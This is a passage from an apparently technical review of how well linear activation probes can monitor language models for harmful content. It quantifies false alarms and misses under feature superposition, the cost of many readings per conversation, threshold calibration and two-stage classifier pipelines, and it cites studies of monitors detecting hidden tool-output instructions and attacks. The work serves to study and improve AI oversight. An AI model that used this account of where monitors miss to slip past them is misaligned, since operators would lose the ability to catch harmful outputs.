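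When identifying the set of active features takes more bits than the activation can carry, Fano's inequality limits the chance of identifying it correctly to roughly the activation's capacity divided by the number of bits needed. A set of 400 active features takes 5,086 bits to identify, so with a capacity of 2,048 bits the chance is at most about 40%.

The membership bound also gives a limit on false alarms. Guo and Li's theorem concerns the information a store contains about the set, and a noisy activation cannot contain more information than its capacity. The last column of this table combines these two results, a step that does not come from a published source. The column assumes one million features, 4,096 dimensions and equal amounts of signal and noise.

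| Active features | Bits to name the set | Matched filter: false alarm rate and miss rate | Lowest possible average false alarm rate at the same miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,468 | 1.2% | no limit above zero |
| 200 | 2,741 | 5.5% | 0.03% |
| 400 | 5,086 | 13% | 1.1% |
| 800 | 9,378 | 21% | 5.5% |

With 200 active features, the matched filter raises more than 100 times as many false alarms as the lower limit. Errors are therefore common in this range more because the read is linear than because capacity is limited. The difference shrinks as more features become active, falling to a factor of four at 800. The limit in the last column applies to any way of encoding features, so the best decoder for a random dictionary has an error rate somewhere between the two columns. Reaching that rate could take an impractical amount of computation.

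### Group testing and the price of certainty

Group testing began as a way to screen people for syphilis with fewer tests. A laboratory mixes several blood samples and tests the mixture, which is positive if at least one sample is. The laboratory then uses the results to identify the k infected people among m. In the analogy with activations, people correspond to features, infected people to active features, and tests to dimensions. A test shows only whether its mixture contains an infected person's sample, while the activation's value in each dimension is the sum of contributions from all the active features.

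T tests have at most 2ᵀ outcomes, so identifying any set of k positives among m items takes at least log₂ C(m, k) tests. The survey *Group Testing* (2019) gives two upper bounds on the chance of success with fewer tests. With 700 tests for 50 infected people among one million, Fano's inequality gives a bound of 89%. A sharper counting bound, 2ᵀ/C(m, k), gives about 10⁻²⁵, so success is essentially impossible even slightly below the minimum number of tests.

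The simplest decoder clears everyone who appears in a negative pool and reports everyone else as infected. This is the rule of a Bloom filter, with each bit as a pool. It judges each person separately, as a linear monitor does with features, and the number of tests it needs depends on which guarantee the user wants:

| Guarantee for 50 infected people among one million | Number of tests |
|---|---|
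| 1% false alarm rate per healthy person, random infected set | about 480 |
| All one million answers right for 99% of random infected sets | about 1,900 |
| All answers right for every possible infected set | at least 2,250; about 77,000 are enough |

The first two figures come from the Bloom filter formula. The third guarantee requires that, for any person and any group of 50 others, at least one of the person's pools contains nobody from the group. *Group Testing* gives a lower bound of order k² log m/log k on the number of tests needed for this guarantee, and random designs achieve the guarantee with order k² log m tests. The lower bound grows at almost exactly the same rate as the number of dimensions that Garg and colleagues require for linear monitors that are right on every input.

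Using a cleverer decoder does not avoid the k² growth in group testing. If a design gives a different result for every set of 2k infected people, adding at most one test makes the simple rule work for every set of k. Choosing each test after seeing the previous results avoids this growth and takes about k log₂(m/k) tests. But an activation corresponds to tests fixed in advance, because all its coordinates are available at once.

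If rare errors are allowed, the number of tests needed falls to order k log m. For very large m, random designs with the best decoder need only slightly more than log₂ C(m, k) tests, as long as k grows no faster than about m^0.41. The survey cites Gilbert and colleagues, who interpret the zero-error requirement as a contest with an adversary who knows the pools and chooses the infected set to cause a mistake.

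### Sums carry more than yes-or-no tests

Activations add features together, and the sum keeps information that a yes-or-no test loses. If two active features contribute to the same coordinate, the total differs from either contribution alone. This is why the joint decoders described earlier can avoid k² growth, while group testing with fixed tests cannot.

Dai and Milenkovic (2008), in *Weighted Superimposed Codes and Constrained Integer Compressed Sensing*, study dictionaries in which the sums of any two different sets of at most k unit vectors are at least a fixed distance apart. Noise shorter than half that distance can then never cause one set to be mistaken for another. For large k, the number of dimensions required is between about

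2k ln m/ln k and 4k ln m/ln k

The lower limit on the number of dimensions, d, comes from sphere packing. Most sums of k unit vectors lie within a ball whose radius is of order √k. Surround each sum with a small ball of fixed radius, and there are roughly mᵏ small balls that must not overlap. About kᵈᐟ² of them fit, so taking logarithms gives k ln m ≤ (d/2) ln k. The upper limit comes from random Gaussian dictionaries. For 50 active features out of one million, the leading terms of the two limits are about 350 and 710 dimensions, although these asymptotic formulas can be inaccurate at k = 50. Dai and Milenkovic show that the limits keep the same order if feature strengths can be any whole numbers from −t to t.

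This guarantee covers every input. For large k, it needs even fewer dimensions than the k log(m/k) of compressed sensing, because the strengths can only be whole numbers. But the obvious decoder for such a dictionary would compare the activation with all 10²³⁵ possible sums.

The k² cost also depends on storing features as directions that add up. Li and colleagues describe a very different encoding, which numbers the features from 1 to m and stores the coefficients of the polynomial

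p(y) = the product of (y − j)² over all active features j

p(i) is zero if feature i is active and at least 1 if it isn't. For a fixed i, p(i) is a weighted sum of the coefficients plus a constant, so a linear probe with a threshold can read any feature without error from only 2k numbers. But for 50 active features out of one million, some coefficients can have hundreds of digits, and a tiny relative error in one of them would make the reading wrong. This makes the code useless in a noisy activation, but it shows that the k² scaling comes from combining linear storage with linear reading.

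### Decoding step by step

Sparse superposition codes come closer to practical decoding. Joseph and Barron (2012), in *Fast Sparse Superposition Codes have Exponentially Small Error Probability*, designed them to send messages through Gaussian noise. The codes use a random dictionary divided into k sections of M directions each. The encoder represents a message of k log₂ M bits by choosing one direction from every section. It transmits the sum of the chosen directions, which has the same form as an activation with k active features.

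The decoder works in rounds:

1. It takes the inner product of the received signal with every direction, after scaling so that an inactive direction gives a reading with standard deviation 1.
2. It accepts every direction whose reading exceeds a threshold slightly above √(2 ln M), which is roughly the highest reading to expect from M inactive directions.
3. It subtracts the accepted directions at their known strengths and repeats the process on what remains.

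Each subtraction uncovers weaker directions, as in iterative hard thresholding. The procedure takes on the order of log M rounds. Joseph and Barron prove that it works at any communication rate below capacity and that, for fixed M, its failure probability falls exponentially as k grows.

That result requires strengths that decrease exponentially from section to section. With equal strengths, the proven rate is only 72% of capacity at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, and 42% at a ratio of 7, because at higher rates no direction stands out enough for the decoder to start. Unequal strengths can therefore help a step-by-step decoder, even though they make interference worse for a linear monitor.

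Joseph and Barron give an example with 65,536 sections of 65,536 directions each and a signal-to-noise ratio of 7. At about half of capacity, the decoder misses at most 1.3% of the active directions, and its false alarms number at most 0.8% of the number of sections. The probability of exceeding these limits is below 0.15%. A second code then corrects the remaining errors.

Most of these conditions don't hold in a language model. Its features do not come in sections with exactly one active member, their strengths vary with the text, and a monitor has only an estimate of the dictionary. There is also no reason to expect a second code that corrects wrong readings. The exponentially small error is evidence that step-by-step decoding can use nearly all the information in an activation, but we can't use it to predict the error rate of a sparse decoder on a real model.

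### Computing features takes more room than storing them

The limits so far concern features already in the activation. A model must also compute those features, and Adler and Shavit show that this needs far more neurons than storing them. Their tasks include computing m pairwise conjunctions, such as "mentions malware *and* claims to be authorised", with both inputs and outputs in superposition, and rearranging m features in an arbitrary order. They prove that each task needs at least order √(m log m) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most order n²/log n features, although they can store a number exponential in n.

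The proof counts the network's possible tasks. There are m! ways to rearrange m features, and a network that can learn any of them needs a different parameter setting for each. The parameters must therefore hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which is of order m log m. A layer with n neurons has about n² parameters, so if each holds a constant number of bits, n must be at least of order √(m log m). Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make some mistakes. The argument applies even if only two features are ever active, so sparsity does not remove the limit. They also construct networks that use order √m · log m neurons to compute pairwise conjunctions without error when the number of active features is bounded.

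For one million features, log₂ m! is 18.5 million bits. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, so each would have to store 1.1 bits. That seems feasible, since Guo and Li's small transformers stored close to 2 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the matrix could rearrange at most about 1.7 million features. A real layer has several matrices, and activations also accumulate features from earlier layers, so m could exceed this figure. Still, the calculation suggests that the number of features a layer computes is closer to the square of its width than to the much larger numbers that spherical codes permit.

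If the model has not computed a conjunction that an operator wants to monitor, a linear probe can approximate it by adding the two feature directions and setting the threshold at 1.5. Li and colleagues show that this probe has about twice the interference variance of a probe that uses one direction, because it responds to features that overlap with either direction. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions and no noise, its false alarm rate on inputs that contain exactly one of the two features is 1.2%. If the model had already computed the conjunction and stored it at full strength in its own direction, a matched filter would have a false alarm rate of 0.07%.

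## From one reading to a whole conversation

The error rates so far apply to single readings, but operators usually block or review whole conversations. A monitor that scores every token takes thousands of readings per conversation, and a single reading above the threshold raises an alarm. The false alarm rate per conversation therefore depends on the number of readings and on how often their errors coincide.

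### The price of many readings

Suppose a harmless conversation gives n independent readings, each with a false alarm rate of p. Then

false alarm rate per conversation = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, the probability p of a false positive on one token is about 3 in a million. The monitor then flags about 5.5% of harmless conversations with 19,000 tokens and about 95% of those with a million tokens.

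A higher threshold can compensate. A monitor that flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations with 20,000 readings each needs a false positive rate of about 5 in 100 million per reading, which requires a threshold 5.3 standard deviations above the mean harmless reading. The table gives the resulting miss rates for separations of 9, 6.4 and 3.2, which correspond to about 50, 100 and 400 active features.

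| Readings per conversation | Threshold for 0.1% false alarms | Miss rate, D = 9 | Miss rate, D = 6.4 | Miss rate, D = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2 in a billion | 0.05% | 46% |
| 200 | 4.4 | 2 in a million | 2.4% | 89% |
| 20,000 | 5.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.0 | 1 in 750 | 34% | 99.7% |

The threshold rises slowly with the number of readings. A monitor with a large separation can tolerate the increase, but one with a separation of 6.4 has little margin left.

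These miss rates assume that the harmful content affects only one reading. If it affects several, the monitor misses the conversation only when all of them fall below the threshold. With a miss rate of 14% per reading and three affected readings, the miss rate for the conversation would be 0.3% if the misses were independent.

### Interference that lasts

Gao notes that, without assuming independence, the rate per conversation can be anywhere from p to np (or 1, if np is larger). It equals p if all the readings in a conversation raise false alarms together, and np if no two ever do. For 19,000 readings at 3 in a million, the range is from 3 in a million to 5.7%, so the 5.5% calculated by assuming independence is close to the worst case.

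Readings in a real conversation are not independent. The feature directions stay the same after training, so a harmless topic that triggers the monitor once is likely to trigger it again whenever it activates the same features.

Neighbouring tokens also share features. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how long a feature's signal lasts in two small language models. After a feature became active, later activations stayed aligned with its direction for a period that varied widely between features. The signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in sentences strung together from unrelated documents, so part of the persistence comes from the subject of the text.

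A simple calculation, not from a published source, shows how much this can matter. Suppose 25 of the 50 active features stay the same throughout a conversation, while the other 25 change at random with every token. The average rate is still 3 in a million per reading, but the monitor flags only 1.1% of harmless 19,000-token conversations instead of 5.5%. Flagged conversations average about five false alarms each. For million-token conversations, the share flagged falls from 95% to 7%, assuming the same 25 features stay active for that long.

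False alarms are concentrated on a few topics. When the 25 lasting features add nothing to the reading, the monitor flags about 1.5 in a million of the 19,000-token conversations. On about one topic in 160, they add 0.195 or more, and at 0.195 the monitor flags 60% of conversations. The average false positive rate can therefore be low even if the monitor interrupts certain users almost every time.

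Shared interference also makes misses coincide. In the earlier example with three harmful readings and a separation of 6.4, the miss rate rises from 0.3% to 2.8% if half of the interference is common to all three.

When false alarms recur, the operator can collect them and use them to retrain the probe. A linear probe can ignore a topic by being perpendicular to the topic's combined direction. Ignoring 50 topics that each add 0.195 would remove about 4% of the signal, while ignoring 400 would remove nearly a quarter. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that harmless expert discussions of biology and chemistry still set off probes, even though the training data in earlier work included substantial harmless text from these fields. They attribute part of the problem to the way probes combine tokens, which can let a few high-scoring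 technical terms decide the result.

The number of active features, k, may also change during a conversation. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out that standard sparse autoencoders assume a roughly constant number of active concepts per token, which would be wrong if concepts accumulate. If they do, the false alarm rate per reading could be much higher late in a long conversation, because it rises steeply with k.

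### What averaging can and cannot remove

Averaging M readings reduces interference only to the extent that it differs between them. If every reading contains the same signal, and the correlation between the interference in any two readings is ρ, averaging multiplies the separation by

√(M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ))

Averaging over M tokens multiplies the separation by √M if the readings are independent, so 16 tokens would raise a separation of 6.4 to 25.6. If the readings have a correlation of 0.5, 16 tokens raise it only to 8.8, and no number of tokens could raise it above 9.1, because averaging does not remove interference that lasts through the whole conversation.

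Averaging also weakens a harmful signal that is shorter than the averaging window. If only one of the 16 tokens carries the signal, averaging reduces the separation in the correlated example from 6.4 to 0.55. Averaging therefore helps when harmful signals last longer than the interference.

Results from Kramár and colleagues show both sides of this trade-off. They tested probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, using thresholds they had chosen on short prompts. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts but missed 99% of attacks. Another probe used the highest score in the prompt for each of 20 learned directions. It missed no attacks but flagged 82% of harmless prompts. If false alarms were independent across tokens, a rate of 2 per million tokens would be enough to produce that figure. A third probe, which averaged scores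 over ten-token windows and used the highest average, flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts and missed 3% of attacks.

Anthropic's probes, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), use a similar compromise. During training, they average the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single token with a spuriously high score cannot flag the conversation. Work by He and colleagues goes further by training the probe on the average of its eight highest-scoring windows and penalizing uneven scores in harmless text. This raised detection at a 1% false alarm rate by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes.

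Disturbances spread through the text are harder to average away than localised ones. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tests how typos affect probes. Combining several token positions reduced the loss from localised disturbances to at most 0.5 percentage points, but spread-out disturbances still caused a loss of about 3.8 points.

The formula also applies to several layers of the model, with ρ as the correlation between their interference. Later layers usually retain much of what earlier layers wrote, so their interference is unlikely to be independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe reading all layers let the fewest attacks through at a fixed refusal rate. Different layers might contain different information about the attack, so this result doesn't show that interference cancelled out. If a harmless topic resembles the target in every layer, reading more layers cannot remove the false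 alarm.

### Many monitors and shared errors

Running many monitors on the same text creates more chances for false alarms. With 1,000 monitors and 20,000 tokens, a combined false alarm rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of about 6.5 standard deviations if all readings are independent. At that threshold, each monitor would miss 53% of individual harmful readings if the separation is 6.4 standard deviations, and 0.6% if it is 9.

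Monitors that use some of the same features often fail together. The expected number of errors can then be a poor guide to the chance of any error, because

expected number of errors = chance of at least one error × average number of errors when there is at least one

Li and colleagues give examples of errors clustering on the same inputs, using their units for pairs of features. In one simulation with about a trillion features, 1,024 of them active, 22% of inputs produced at least one error. The expected number of errors was 31 per input, so inputs with any errors had about 140 on average. Errors cluster because an unusually high reading for one feature affects every pair that includes it.

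In their most extreme example, with 1,024⁶⁴ features, none of the 4,096 simulated inputs produced an error. Yet the expected number of errors, which they calculated from the exact distribution, was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ per input. Estimating this number from the simulation would have given zero, with a standard error of zero. The 4,096 successes show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.07% of inputs produce any error, but the simulation doesn't bound how many errors those inputs produce.

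If the first alarm blocks the conversation, later alarms have no further effect, so the operator needs to know the chance that a conversation triggers any alarm. If staff review every alarm separately, their workload depends on the expected number of alarms per conversation. A test on a few thousand conversations can measure the chance of any alarm well and still badly underestimate the expected number.

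### Setting the threshold on whole conversations

An operator can avoid assuming anything about how readings depend on one another by calibrating on complete conversations. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a safe sequence as a false alarm if any step crosses the threshold. They set the threshold using the share of safe calibration sequences that would raise at least one alarm. This allows any dependence between steps within a sequence, but the calibration sequences must be representative of those in deployment.

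This method needs at least 999 harmless conversations to keep the false alarm rate at or below 0.1% on average over possible calibration sets. For 95% confidence that the particular threshold chosen meets that rate, Gao's formula gives a minimum of 2,995 independent conversations. Each conversation counts as one sample, even if it has 20,000 tokens.

Schirmer and colleagues' method kept the false alarm rate within the target in tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. The scores came mostly from separate verifier models, not activation probes. The method controls only the chosen error rate, so a weak score still leads to many misses. The guarantee also would not carry over from short calibration conversations to much longer ones.

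Gao's October 2026 study applies the same approach to activation monitors, with four prediction tasks:

- whether a user's input is high-stakes
- whether a language model will refuse a request
- whether an agent will carry out an instruction hidden in a tool's output
- whether a browser agent will fail its task

For each task, Gao compared a monitor based on visible text, one based on activations, and a joint monitor that used both. He set the thresholds on separate calibration cases to keep the false alarm rate to at most 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, then applied them unchanged to the test cases. The table shows the results for the joint monitor.

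| Task | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | 5% limit: false alarms / detected | 10% limit: false alarms / detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| Refusal | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| Hidden instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20% / 58% |
| Browser task | 23 | 0.871 | no valid threshold | no valid threshold |

No monitor reached Gao's target of 80% detection at both limits. Adding activations to the visible text improved detection at the 5% limit by 26 and 11 percentage points on the first two tasks, but did not improve it on the hidden-instruction task.

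The browser task had too few independent calibration cases to set a threshold. On the hidden-instruction task, the monitors' false alarm rate was twice the 10% limit. The activation monitor raised 14 false alarms on 75 cases. Gao calculates that the probability of so many would be 0.2% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

The definition of a case also affected the results. Each hidden-instruction case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted. Gao also recalibrated the monitors for a single attempt per case. At the 5% limit, the text monitor detected 5 of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt, compared with 2 of 38 with ten. The joint monitor detected 2 of 14 with one attempt and 1 of 38 with ten. The numbers are small, but the direction of the difference is consistent with the effect of taking many readings. More readings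 create more opportunities for a false alarm, so they require a higher threshold, which makes detection harder.

### Rare harm and the second stage

When harm is rare, most of a monitor's flags can be false alarms even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor has 95% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate, both per conversation. Among 10 million conversations, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, is 0.9%. Reaching 50% precision would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 105,000.

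A second classifier can check the flagged conversations. Suppose its recall is 95%, its false alarm rate is 1%, and its errors are independent of the monitor's. It flags 90 of the 95 harmful conversations and only 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones, which raises the precision to 47%. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe this as multiplying likelihood ratios. A classifier's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its false alarm rate, here 950 for the monitor and 95 for the second classifier. They add that the benefit disappears if the two classifiers' errors are correlated.

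Medical testing has the same problem. For a rare disease, a single positive test is weak evidence. Repeating the test helps as long as the results are independent given the patient's true condition, as *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains. For two dependent tests, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* gives a formula that translates to

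false alarm rate of both stages together = f₁f₂ + c

f₁ and f₂ are the stages' separate false alarm rates, and c is the covariance between their false alarms. Because f₁f₂ is tiny, even a small covariance can far exceed it. The number of confirmed harmful conversations is 90 throughout the table.

| Share of the monitor's false alarms that the second stage confirms | False alarms left | Precision |
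|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 47% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 3% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.9% |

The 30% row corresponds to a correlation of only 0.09 between the two stages' false alarms. Two classifiers can therefore seem almost independent on ordinary traffic and still share far too many errors. The operator needs to measure the second stage's false alarm rate on harmless conversations that the first stage flagged, rather than on all traffic. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* warns that estimates are generally biased if they ignore that earlier results decided who took a later test.

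Dependence between the two stages has the opposite effect on harmful conversations. If both stages miss the same ones, the second stage flags every harmful conversation that the first caught, so the combined recall stays at 95% instead of falling to 90%.

Errors from random interference should be fairly easy for a text classifier to correct, because it doesn't read the activation in which the features overlap. Errors from ambiguous content are harder to correct, because both stages may flag a harmless question about pathogens, especially if they were trained on the same labels.

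Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with a text classifier's also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. However, they measured the correlation on attempted attacks, so it mainly concerns missed attacks and doesn't show that the probe's false alarms on harmless text are independent of the classifier's.

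A second stage also lets the first use a lower threshold, because a false alarm there only triggers an extra check. The first stage of Anthropic's system passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, while the whole system flagged 0.05%. For a monitor with a separation of 6.4 and 20,000 independent readings per conversation, raising the permitted false alarm rate from 0.1% to 5.5% would reduce the miss rate for a single harmful reading from 14% to 3%.

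Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one and flags those that score above the upper one, and a language model classifies the rest. The language model can therefore correct both false positives and false negatives, but only for prompts that score between the thresholds. If interference pushes a harmful prompt's score below the lower threshold, the probe clears the prompt without passing it to the language model.

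## Whether trained language models meet the assumptions

The error rates calculated so far depend on five assumptions: features add linearly, they outnumber the dimensions, several unrelated features are active at once, the monitored property is itself a feature, and training has not protected its direction from interference. Most of the calculations also assume that feature directions are random. Trained models meet some of these assumptions much better than others.

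Testing the assumptions is hard because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Researchers mostly estimate them with sparse autoencoders, and a good score for an autoencoder is only weak evidence that it has found the right directions. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) with autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

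### Do features add up?

Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct a large part of an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, as the first premise requires. In Vompa's autoencoder tests, the sum explained 70% to 76% of the variance in CLIP's activations and 99.9% in Qwen3-4B's. Capturing a few extremely strong features is probably enough for a high score in Qwen3-4B, so the 99.9% is limited evidence for the premise. The reconstructions also raised Qwen3-4B's loss, so the missing 0.1% contains information that the model uses.

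The part of an activation that the sum of features doesn't capture can still affect a monitor's score. Suppose that 100 unit-strength features explain 70% of the variance. If the remaining 30% behaves like noise, it adds as much interference as another 43 features. In 4,096 dimensions with a threshold of 0.5, this raises the false alarm rate from 0.07% to 0.4%.

Real activations also have a non-zero average μ, which the simple model ignores. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits each reading into a fixed shift ⟨w, μ⟩ and a part that varies with the input. The operator can cancel the shift by moving the threshold, but the usual estimate ‖h‖/√d still overestimates the spread of a reading, because ‖h‖ includes the average. If the average accounts for half of the squared length of h, the true spread is 71% of that estimate. A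 false alarm rate calculated as 0.07% from the estimate would then really be about 3 in a million once the operator corrects the threshold for the shift.

### How many features there are

The second premise, that m is larger than d, certainly holds at the output of a language model. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, each with its own output direction.

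The evidence on the number of features in the middle layers comes from learned dictionaries. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that Anthropic trains dictionaries with tens of millions of features and may ultimately need billions. But researchers choose a dictionary's size, and it can be far from the number of features in the model. The size is an undercount if the dictionary misses rare features and an overcount if several learned features describe the same thing.

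Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how the second error could become very large. They trained autoencoders on points from a circle, which is a single two-dimensional feature. The autoencoders kept lowering their loss by dividing the circle among dozens of learned features, each active on a short arc. In a simulation with one common feature that could be divided this way and many ordinary ones, a dictionary of 100 million learned features found only 3 million features in the data. It is unknown whether real dictionaries behave like this. When the points' distance from the centre of the circle also varied, the autoencoders stopped subdividing early.

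This uncertainty has little effect on the predicted error of one monitor, which hardly depends on m.

### How many are active, and how strongly

The number of active features, k, matters far more, and published values depend heavily on the tool. In many autoencoders, the researcher sets k in advance. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) used k = 20 for Gemma 2 2B, and Vompa used 32.

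*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares two autoencoders on the same tokens. The standard one scores each feature by its inner product with the activation, so activations with a large norm raise all the scores, while the other uses cosine similarity, which ignores the norm. On tokens where features unique to the cosine version were active, the standard version had 328 active features per token, compared with 122 for the cosine version. Many of the standard version's features only detected the size of the activation's norm.

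The table puts these four values into the formula for random directions, with d = 4,096 and a threshold of 0.5 in every case.

| Where k comes from | k | Predicted false alarm rate per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Set by Miller and colleagues | 20 | less than 1 in a trillion |
| Set by Vompa | 32 | 8 in a billion |
| Cosine autoencoder | 122 | 0.2% |
| Standard autoencoder | 328 | 3.9% |

The predictions differ by a factor of more than a billion, so an autoencoder's active-feature count alone is not a usable estimate of k.

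Unequal feature strengths add to the problem. Vompa found that strengths in Qwen3-4B fall steeply from the strongest feature downwards, while those in CLIP are more even. Suppose a long list of features is active, each 90% as strong as the one before it. For a monitor of the strongest feature, the effective number of interfering features K is 4.3. For a monitor of the 20th feature, it is about 290, which in 4,096 dimensions gives a false alarm rate of 2.9% with the threshold midway between the two mean readings. Adding another hundred features at the weak end of the list would barely change either value of K. The error rate therefore depends much more on how prominent the harmful property is in the activation than on the number of active features.

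Some features are not sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines learned features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. A feature of strength 10 that is active on half of all tokens adds as much variance to a monitor's readings as 25 ordinary features. If it is active on 99% of tokens, it adds only as much variance as one ordinary feature, because it shifts nearly all readings by the same amount.

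### Overlaps are normal on average, with exceptions

Random directions in d dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, and averages in trained models are close to this. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) measured the output layers of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each vocabulary token as a feature. The mean squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/d. Overlap in the 40 dictionaries that Borobia and colleagues analysed was also fairly close to the theoretical minimum.

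However, an average can hide a few very large overlaps. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses a more sensitive measure, which averages each feature's largest absolute overlap with any other feature. For 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, this measure would be about 0.09. Michaud and colleagues examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, and found nearest neighbours much closer than chance would produce. In some of these autoencoders, between 10 and 100 learned features had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97.

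Such a near-duplicate hardly affects the average. In a random dictionary of 65,536 features, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to about 28. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.97 adds 0.94, or about 3%. Yet it sets off the monitor whenever it is active at full strength. Whether that alarm is false depends on what the neighbour represents. If the autoencoder has split a single curved feature into these two directions, both may represent the same harmful content, in which case the alarm is correct.

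Large overlaps also occur between features whose meanings seem unrelated. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, searched dictionaries of 32,768 learned features for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. They had a language model describe each feature, grouped features with similar descriptions, and sampled pairs from different groups in bands of increasing overlap. The highest band contained overlaps above 0.4. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, an overlap of 0.4 is 11 times the typical overlap between random directions, and a dictionary of 32,768 random directions would almost certainly contain no pair that overlaps this much. Some of the sampled pairs may seem unrelated only because a description was wrong.

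Reading vectors provide indirect evidence that interference isn't random. If it were, the best vector for reading a feature would be nearly parallel to the feature's own direction, as in a matched filter. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares the vector an autoencoder uses to read each feature with the direction it uses to write it. The mean cosine was about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B, about 0.55 in its early layers, and well below the Gemma values in Llama-3.1-8B. With random interference, a cosine of 0.8 would raise K by 56%. Training may produce tilted vectors despite this increase because they avoid particular features that often interfere, but absorption can also tilt them.

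### Large overlaps that do nothing

An overlap causes an error only if the other feature is active on the input being monitored. Research on interference weights illustrates how rarely that may happen. If two layers both store features in superposition, the connections between their features overlap too, and some exist only because of the compression. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights. A linear probe is similar because its inner product with a feature direction is the weight of a connection from that feature to the alarm.

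In the toy models of Olah and colleagues, useful and accidental weights could be equally large, so size did not distinguish them. A follow-up, Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same in a trained one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" favoured "utions" as the next token. That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect the weight had made the predictions worse.

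The researchers expanded the network into about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs, ranked them by their effect on the predictions, and found that most made almost no difference. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The effects varied over ten orders of magnitude, although the weights were roughly normally distributed. The same group had earlier observed in Claude 3.5 Haiku that many connections went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they linked were never active together.

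This suggests that many of a monitor's overlaps are harmless on ordinary text, while a small number cause most of the interference. The comparison is limited because a single probe lacks the other paths that can outweigh a bad connection inside the network.

### Features that occur together

The calculation for random directions assumes that positive and negative interference are equally likely. This assumption fails if the model arranges its features according to which ones occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies such arrangements in small autoencoders where the true features are known. Each feature is one of 10,000 words, and an input lists which of them appear in a passage from Wikipedia. The network compresses this list into far fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct it.

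The network's output for word i is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the word's direction, which need not have length 1. The sum runs over the other words, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The correct output is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise.

The output for "Christmas" is 0.2 when it is the only word in the input. Interference from words such as "December" and "day" supplies much of the rest, because their directions overlap positively with that of "Christmas". In 81% of the test passages that contain "Christmas", the output is closer to 1 with the surrounding words than without them. Passages about December that don't mention Christmas could cause false positives, but a negative offset suppresses them. If all twelve months appear together, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel.

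The offset applies to every passage, so it also weakens the output for "Christmas" in a passage about July. Suppose, for example, the word contributes 0.7, the usual context contributes 0.5, and the offset is −0.5. The output is then 0.7 for Christmas in December, 0.2 for Christmas in July, and 0 for December without Christmas. Before the offset, the last two cases differ by only 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and no choice of offset can widen that gap.

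Recovering other words depends even more on context. The network's output for "Beatles" was near zero when the word appeared alone, but it recovered the word fairly well from passages that also contained related words. Prieto and colleagues found that tight compression and weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, encourage this arrangement. They also found clusters of related words in a two-layer transformer but did not test a full-size language model.

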